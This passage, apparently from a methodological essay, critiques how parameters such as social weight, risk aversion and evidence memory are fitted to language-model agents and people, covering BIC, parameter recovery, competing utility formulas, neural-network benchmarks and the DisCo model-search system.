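These results are better evidence than the questionnaire that something inside the model influences choices between short-term and long-term options. They do not confirm the fitted rate, because researchers could also find a probe that distinguishes two preferences, and a direction that makes one of them more likely, in an agent that followed the 100-day rule. To match k with an internal quantity, they would need to show that a push of a given size changes the model's point of indifference by the amount the formula predicts, at several delays and for several sums. If the changes at different delays implied different values of k, the formula would be wrong, even though researchers could locate and alter the model's temporal preference.

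The deadline test supports the same conclusion. The model's internal activity represents time horizons in an orderly way, but its choices did not respect a stated deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that this rich internal representation has a weak influence on behaviour.

### Social weight and responsibility

A more direct test fits a parameter to one behaviour and measures a second behaviour in the same agents. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with human results for comparison. The 800 agents were all copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, and each was instructed to adopt one of three attitudes to risk. Each agent chose among nine numbered locations. An agent earned x² points at location x, but higher-numbered locations carried a greater risk of an attack, in which it lost 10 points. After 120 rounds alone, each agent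 played 60 rounds with a partner. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result, and each agent then said how much of the credit or blame was its own.

The fitted parameter is the social weight w, which describes how far an agent moves toward the location it expects its partner to choose. At w = 0 the agent considers only its own preference, and at w = 1 only its partner's. The average w was 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for 764 people who had played the same game. The other behaviour is self-serving bias, the share of credit an agent claims for successes minus the share of blame it accepts for failures. People who gave their partners more weight showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation was −0.15 among the agents.

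Partners who choose nearby locations have less to compromise about and less reason to divide the blame unequally, so distance alone could produce such a correlation. When Okada and colleagues controlled for distance, the correlation fell to −0.13 in people and to −0.04 in the agents, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the agents' judgements of responsibility are unrelated to their willingness to compromise.

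The evidence that agents differ from people in this respect is mixed. Neither the raw correlations (p = 0.063) nor the controlled ones (p = 0.22) differ significantly between the two groups, but a regression that also includes the partner's weight shows a difference (p = 0.011). Even in people, w accounts for only about 6% of the variation in bias before the control for distance. The agents' judgements also varied little, since they divided responsibility equally in 74% of rounds and the average agent used only about two of the five possible answers. A smaller run of 100 agents without instructed attitudes supports the conclusion better, because the bias there was unrelated to an agent's own weight.

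Fixing β at 5, as Okada and colleagues did, can also distort the estimates of w. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and always chooses location 5, and expects its partner to choose 5 as well. On the fitted model's scale, let location 5 have a value of 1 to the agent, with the value falling by 0.25 for each step away. At w = 0, the model gives the agent's actual choice a probability of only 56%. At w = 1, the probability rises to 75%, because the term for the partner's expected location falls off more steeply. The fit would therefore give w = 1, the value for an agent that follows its partner completely, even though this agent ignores its partner. If β had been free to rise, both values of w would have fitted the choices equally well, and w would have remained undetermined.

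The estimates fit this explanation. The average w was 0.31 and 0.39 in the two kinds of pair whose members had chosen similar locations when alone, but 0.00 and 0.12 in the two kinds whose members had chosen locations further apart. Agents may really pay more attention to similar partners, but the fixed β would produce the same pattern. The fixed β would also explain why the relation between w and bias disappeared after controlling for distance.

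The fitted risk parameter was more reliable for ranking risk preferences than for measuring them. It rose steadily across eight instructions from cautious to bold, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But Okada and colleagues told their risk-averse agents that the best choice has the highest average payoff. An agent that followed this instruction exactly would be risk neutral, with a parameter of 1, yet the average estimate was 0.33. As with the personas in the social dilemmas, this gap could come from either the agents or the fitted model. In the paired experiment, nearly a third of the agents had a risk parameter at the upper limit of 1.5, compared with 5% of people, so the estimates for many of the boldest agents are only lower bounds.

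Like the repeated runs in the bandit study, these agents are copies of one language model. They differ only in their instructed attitudes to risk, so it is unclear what lasting trait a correlation across them could reflect. A more informative test would compare many language models, or train copies of one model to weight their partners differently and see whether their judgements of responsibility also change.

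## What extra parameters buy and what they cost

Okada and colleagues fixed β at 5, which may have distorted the social weight they wanted to measure. Leaving β free would have removed that distortion, but they would then have had to estimate one more parameter from the same choices. Extra parameters usually improve a model's predictions but make each estimate less certain. The clearest measurement of both effects comes from a study of people, not artificial agents.

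### What the Bayesian information criterion measures

A model always fits at least as well as any restricted version of itself, so researchers need a way to decide whether an extra parameter is worth having. The Bayesian information criterion charges for each one:

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the likelihood at the best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. With 100 choices, each parameter adds a penalty of 4.6 points, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the observed choices more than ten times as probable.

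BIC depends on the maximum of the likelihood, but not on how sharply the likelihood falls away from it. If one model's likelihood has a sharp peak and another's has an equally high ridge along which it hardly changes, two models with the same number of parameters get the same BIC, although the data leave the second model's parameters almost undetermined. Adding a wholly redundant parameter makes BIC worse, because it increases the penalty without improving the fit. But adding two parameters that together improve the fit can improve BIC, even if a change in one can almost perfectly offset a change in the other.

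BIC approximates the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Calculating that average exactly would not help, because many parameter values along a ridge fit well, and this raises the average.

### Seven parameters from sixty choices

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 73 people play short allocation games. In each game a chooser picked one of two divisions of points between herself and a passive partner, with every payoff a random whole number from 1 to 5. Participants sometimes chose and sometimes predicted another player's choice. Stanley and colleagues built 526 utility formulas by switching 17 features on and off, and fitted each formula separately to each participant. BIC selected one with seven parameters:

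utility = s·(own gain)^γ₁ + a·(partner's gain)^γ₂ − envy·(points behind)^γ₃ − guilt·(points ahead)^γ₃

A gain is the difference from what the other option offers. The weights s and a represent self-interest and altruism.

They then tested parameter recovery for the best formula of each size. They simulated 73 choosers with parameters drawn evenly from the permitted range, gave each one 60 games, and refitted the formula. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between true and recovered values.

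| Parameters | Typical probability given to a response | BIC above the lowest | The same, charging for every participant's parameters | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1,444 | 355 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 65% | 769 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 67% | 442 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 68% | 237 | 118 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 68% | 188 | 392 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 69% | 135 | 662 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 69% | 0 | 850 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 69% | 27 | 1,200 | 0.49 |
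| 9 | 69% | 17 | 1,513 | 0.44 |

The second and fourth columns are calculated from the published log-likelihoods and the number of responses, which the BIC scores imply is roughly 6,900. Going from two parameters to seven raises the typical probability the model assigns to a response by only four percentage points and lowers average parameter recovery from 0.89 to 0.63.

The choice of the seven-parameter formula also depends on how one counts parameters. Stanley and colleagues set k at 7, but they estimated seven parameters for each of 73 people, or 511 in all. If the penalty counts every participant's parameters, the three-parameter formula scores best, with the two-parameter formula 4 points behind it and the seven-parameter formula 850 points behind.

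Stanley and colleagues tested whether BIC can find the right formula by simulating choices from a known one, mainly the winning seven-parameter formula. BIC ranked the known formula first among all 526 whenever each simulated participant played more than 76 games, and the real participants played 120. But because most of the simulations used the seven-parameter formula, they can't show whether BIC would also choose it when a simpler one is true. Even when BIC finds the right formula, its parameters may be hard to estimate accurately. In the seven-parameter formula, recovery was 0.86 for altruism, 0.83 for self-interest, 0.71 for envy, 0.67 for the altruism exponent and 0.60 for guilt. For the other two exponents it was 0.39 and 0.37, so the true values account for only about 15% of the variation in those estimates.

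The exponents are so hard to recover because different combinations of guilt weight and exponent can produce nearly the same choices. Suppose one person has a guilt weight of 0.20 and an exponent of 1.4, and another has 0.26 and 1.2. Being ahead by one, two, three or four points lowers the first person's utility by 0.20, 0.53, 0.93 and 1.39, and the second's by 0.26, 0.60, 0.97 and 1.37. With β = 1, close to the participants' average, their choice probabilities never differ by more than about two percentage points, which is too little to detect in sixty choices.

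The exponents matter even to a reader interested only in the weights. The number of points a player is ahead minus the number she is behind always equals her payoff minus her partner's, so the four weights are not identifiable if all the exponents are 1. If the weights apply directly to the payoffs, a player with a self-interest of 0.7, an altruism of 0.2 and no envy or guilt values 4 points for herself and 2 for her partner at 3.2, and the reverse at 2.2. A player with a self-interest of 0.9, no altruism, a guilt of 0.2 and an envy of −0.2 gives these and all other outcomes the same values as the first player does. Only curvature can separate altruism from guilt, and these choices determine curvature least well. The study's finding that people dislike being ahead (an average guilt of 0.26) more than being behind (an average envy of 0.02) also depends on curvature, because switching from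 the first player's weights to the second's raises guilt and lowers envy.

Recovery also depends on which agents the researcher simulates. The six-parameter formula is the seven-parameter one with self-interest fixed at 1, yet recovery of guilt drops from 0.60 to 0.19. This is probably because many choosers simulated from the seven-parameter formula had almost no self-interest, so guilt had more influence on their choices. Real participants had an average self-interest of 0.68. They also differed less in altruism than the simulated choosers, with a standard deviation of 0.27 instead of 0.58. With the same amount of estimation error, a correlation of 0.86 between true and estimated altruism in the more varied group would fall to 0.61 in the less varied one.

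Group averages are more reliable. Stanley and colleagues simulated new choices from the participants' fitted values, refitted the formula and compared the averages. The average for guilt was off by 0.03 standard deviations, those for self-interest and altruism by 0.18, and those for the two poorly recovered exponents by 0.31 and 0.37. Both exponents' averages came out closer to 1 than the values used in the simulation, so this error doesn't explain why the original fitted averages, 0.83 and 1.38, differ from 1. However, the test assumes that everyone follows the formula.

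Averages of ratios need more care, because the ratio of self-interest to altruism becomes huge when altruism is close to zero. According to the study's summary, most people weight their own payoff about nine times more than a stranger's, but that figure is the mean of 30 individual ratios. The same people's self-interest averaged 75.5% of the two weights combined, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one.

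### Twelve parameters from thirteen thousand choices

Language models can supply far more data. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* fits twelve free parameters to each agent in its button task, using about 13,000 choices for most language models. The biased button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. Up to three buttons are randomly unavailable in each round, which helps distinguish an agent that follows the evidence from one that repeats its last choice. A perfect player names the biased button in 68% of games, and people did so in about 61%.

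The decision model starts from exact Bayesian evidence. A red result adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the log-odds that a button is the biased one rather than another, and a green result subtracts 1.61. A memory parameter describes how the agent weights this evidence. If it is positive, old results fade; if it is negative, the first results dominate; if it is zero, all results count equally. The weighted evidence then enters a softmax rule with one inverse temperature for the final answer, β_final, and another for sampling, which rises during the game to β_sample. (The paper uses β for memory and other symbols for these two.) The remaining parameters cover preferences for particular letters, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and invalid answers.

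| Agent | Memory | β_sample | β_final | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, pooled | 0.08 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low effort | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | −0.01 | 0.63 | 2.06 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | −0.01 | 0.60 | 1.61 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.34 | 2.04 | 0.25 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

Losses are in percentage points. With a memory of −2.34, the second result counts a tenth as much as the first, and the third counts a hundredth as much as the first. Even with the small human value, the first result in a 15-round game counts only a third as much as the last.

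To check these parameters, the study fits each agent 15 times, using three training sets and five starting points. If different starting points lead to different values, the likelihood has a flat region or several peaks. Variation between training sets reflects the limited data, but it understates the uncertainty because any two sets share half their games. The study also runs a recovery test at each agent's fitted values and reports that the parameters recover. It plots these results without a numerical summary, so they can't be compared directly with the correlations in the allocation games. It warns that memory is only weakly identifiable for agents that choose almost at random, because how an agent weights evidence has little effect on its choices if it barely uses that evidence.

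The third check plots the likelihood as two parameters vary and the others stay at their best-fitting values. A bowl means the data determine both parameters, and a diagonal valley means a change in one can offset a change in the other. The study describes the surfaces as well behaved and shows them for the pooled human data, GPT-5 mini with high effort, and the perfect player. This check can miss a tradeoff among three parameters. For example, adding the same constant to the utilities of all three options in a choice changes no prediction, but a plot that varies two of the utilities and fixes the third still shows a bowl.

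The fitted values show that some parameters offset each other. Three language-model fits have a memory parameter below −1, and the same three have the highest β_sample of all 36. An agent that remembers little beyond the first result has little evidence to act on, so only a high β_sample can explain any response to evidence. The β_sample of gpt-oss-20b with low effort, read alone, suggests that it follows the evidence more closely than people do, but its sampling loss is almost eight times theirs.

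The limits set on the parameter search affect other estimates. In 11 of the 36 fits, the repetition parameter is at its lower limit of 0.05, so those fits can't show whether the agents tend to avoid their last choice. The perfect player never errs, so any β_final above its estimate of 10.5 should fit at least as well.

The difference in sampling between people and language models holds despite these problems. All eight models run with high effort have memory values within 0.06 of zero, so their β_sample values, which range from 0.45 to 0.79, are comparable with one another and roughly comparable with the human value of 1.74. The sampling losses, which don't depend on the fitted model, differ in the same direction in every case, although the difference is not significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro. β_final also rose with effort in all eight models that the study tested at both levels.

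By contrast, β_final doesn't separate people from high-effort models, whose values run from 1.60 to 2.06. gpt-oss-120b has a lower β_final than people but less than half their inference loss. In the fit, fading memory accounts for part of people's extra errors. But the fit treats 46 people as a single agent, even though their success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, so its values may not describe any of them.

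The study also compares its fit with the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b. In one example game, the evidence shifted from button C to button A near the end. The fit predicted that the model would switch to A at high effort and stay with C at low effort, and the model's internal activity moved accordingly. But the researchers located each button's region of activity by averaging over rounds in which the model chose that button. Activity that only reflected the current choice would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that the model has a memory like the fitted one.

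### When several formulas fit

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared many families of utility function instead of adding parameters to one. They fitted these families, which included linear, power and exponential utility and prospect theory, to the choices six small language models made between pairs of lotteries. The best family predicted 93.9% of held-out choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 82.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It predicted between 69.6% and 74.9% for a mathematical model and the base versions of those two models, and only 60.1% for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

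Wang and colleagues warn against interpreting a utility function that predicts poorly. Fit thresholds for prospect theory serve the same purpose. They conclude that the base and reasoning models follow a more complicated rule. But noise lowers accuracy even when the formula is right, just as it lowers the pseudo-R². Asking the same question repeatedly would show how much of the poor prediction is due to noise.

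High accuracy doesn't settle which utility family is right either. Suppose one agent has utility √x and another has the exponential utility 1 − e^(−0.00345x). Both value an even chance of $100 or $200 at $145.71. For even chances of $100 or $140, and of $160 or $200, their valuations differ by about 15 cents, so choices at these stakes would hardly distinguish the two formulas. With payoffs ten times as large, the first agent values an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000 at $1,457 and the second at $1,192. A researcher with only the small-stakes data can report that the agent is mildly risk-averse between $100 and $200, but any prediction she makes for larger stakes comes from her choice of formula.

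Near-ties could also affect comparisons between agents. All six language models scored "average" on a standard risk questionnaire, but their best-fitting families differed. Wang and colleagues regard the fits as a finer-grained profile. If two families predict a model's choices almost equally well, however, which one fits best may be due to chance. The margin over the second-best family would show whether the difference between two profiles is real.

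In the allocation games, Stanley and colleagues found that 37 of their 73 participants were better described by a second seven-parameter formula, which treats payoffs as gains or losses relative to 3, the middle of the range. Allowing both formulas raised predictive performance from 95.4% to 98.1% of the achievable improvement over chance. The difference is small, but the second formula weights a partner's gains and losses separately, so "altruism" no longer means the same thing for all participants.

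### Flexible networks as a benchmark

Comparing formulas shows which is best, but all of them may be poor. Researchers can estimate how much the formulas miss by training a flexible neural network on the same choices. A recurrent network stores a few numbers, updates them after each choice and reward, and uses them to predict the next choice. It can learn habits that nobody thought to include in a formula. In the exploration task of Luo and colleagues, networks predicted people's choices better than the standard model did.

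Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) keep the network very small, which makes it possible to plot how its internal state changes after a reward or a loss. The individual weights still mean little, because swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Interpretation therefore has to rest on how the network behaves.

Models should be compared on the probabilities they assign to choices, not on accuracy. The agent described earlier chooses A 98% of the time when A comes first and half the time when A comes second. A softmax model with no order effect gives A a probability of 74% in both orders. It always predicts A and is right 74% of the time, which is also the best a perfect predictor can do. But the perfect predictor's average log-likelihood per choice is −0.39, compared with −0.57 for the softmax model and −0.69 for a coin toss. The softmax model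 therefore achieves only 40% of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over a coin toss, although its accuracy is as high as possible.

A network with too little data or training can score below the ceiling. If it beats the simple model, the simple model is missing something, but if it doesn't, either the simple model is complete or the network may be poor. With a language model, the researcher can measure the ceiling directly by presenting exactly the same history many times and recording how often each answer occurs.

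### Rejecting correlated parameters automatically

A network shows only that something is missing, whereas DisCo, the search system from *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, supplies a formula for it. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes candidate decision models as short programs and revises the best ones. DisCo's Validator rejects any program that uses the choice it should predict or anything that happened later. DisCo then fits each remaining program to the first half of each participant's trials and calculates BIC on the second half. Each run evaluates 200 candidates.

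Another component, the Cleaner, periodically looks for pairs of parameters with strongly correlated estimates, and for parameters that hardly vary between participants. It asks the language model to remove or merge them, and keeps the simpler program if its BIC is about as good. On people whose data played no part in the search, the resulting models beat standard ones in three tasks:

| Task | Best standard model, BIC | DisCo from a blank start | DisCo from a standard model |
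|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Each DisCo score is an average over five runs, and for planning the last column uses the better of two starting models. Starting from an established theory helped in planning but led to worse models in the other two tasks. The formula such a search returns therefore depends on the starting model as well as the data.

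A parameter can have low correlations and still be unidentifiable. If it has no effect on the predictions, its estimate depends on where the search started. The estimates then vary widely between participants and correlate with nothing, so the parameter passes both of the Cleaner's tests.

The allocation games come close to this case. The largest correlation between any two of the seven parameters was −0.48, which is within a typical threshold. The two exponents with the worst recovery also varied most between participants, with standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.70. Values spread evenly over the permitted range, from 0.02 to 2, would have a standard deviation of only 0.57, so many estimates must lie near the two ends. Both exponents would probably pass a filter for low correlation and high variation, although 60 choices barely determine them.

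The filter can also reject good parameters. Stanley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between estimates of altruism and envy, but more altruistic people may really be more envious. A well-designed experiment can measure two traits separately even when they are strongly correlated. To check whether the estimation method itself produces a correlation, a researcher can run a recovery test, which simulates agents whose traits are unrelated and shows whether their estimates are correlated anyway. Running this test on every candidate would be slow, but DisCo could run it on the few finalists.

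### A simple wrong model or a complicated one

With 60 choices from each person, there is a good case for using a two-parameter model even though it is known to be wrong. Its estimates are precise enough to compare individuals, and leaving out the extra parameters lowers the typical probability by only four points. If the omitted terms distort every agent's estimates in the same way, the ranking of agents may still be right, which the projection reading of the bandit fits relies on. A researcher can also work out by hand how a small model will fail.

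But precise estimates can measure something other than what the parameters are named for. The three-parameter formula in the table has no altruism term. Suppose someone values a partner's points at 0.3 of her own and doesn't care about inequality. With an exponent of 1, the formula fits her choices perfectly with a guilt of 0.23 and an envy of −0.23. A recovery test would return both numbers, and neither BIC nor a flexible network would reveal a problem, because the formula already captures everything predictable in her choices. Comparing people doesn't remove the error, because a more altruistic person gets a higher guilt estimate.

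The case for richer models is stronger with artificial agents. If a parameter is identifiable, its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so 13,000 choices give estimates about 15 times as precise as 60 do, but the bias from an omitted term doesn't shrink. Extra choices don't help when parameters offset each other exactly, as altruism and guilt do without curvature. In that case the researcher needs different questions or an explicit convention.

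She can also fit both kinds of model and check whether the parameter she cares about changes. In the four-armed bandit task, dropping the repetition term removed most of people's estimated uncertainty bonus, and a researcher who fitted only the smaller model would not have known this.
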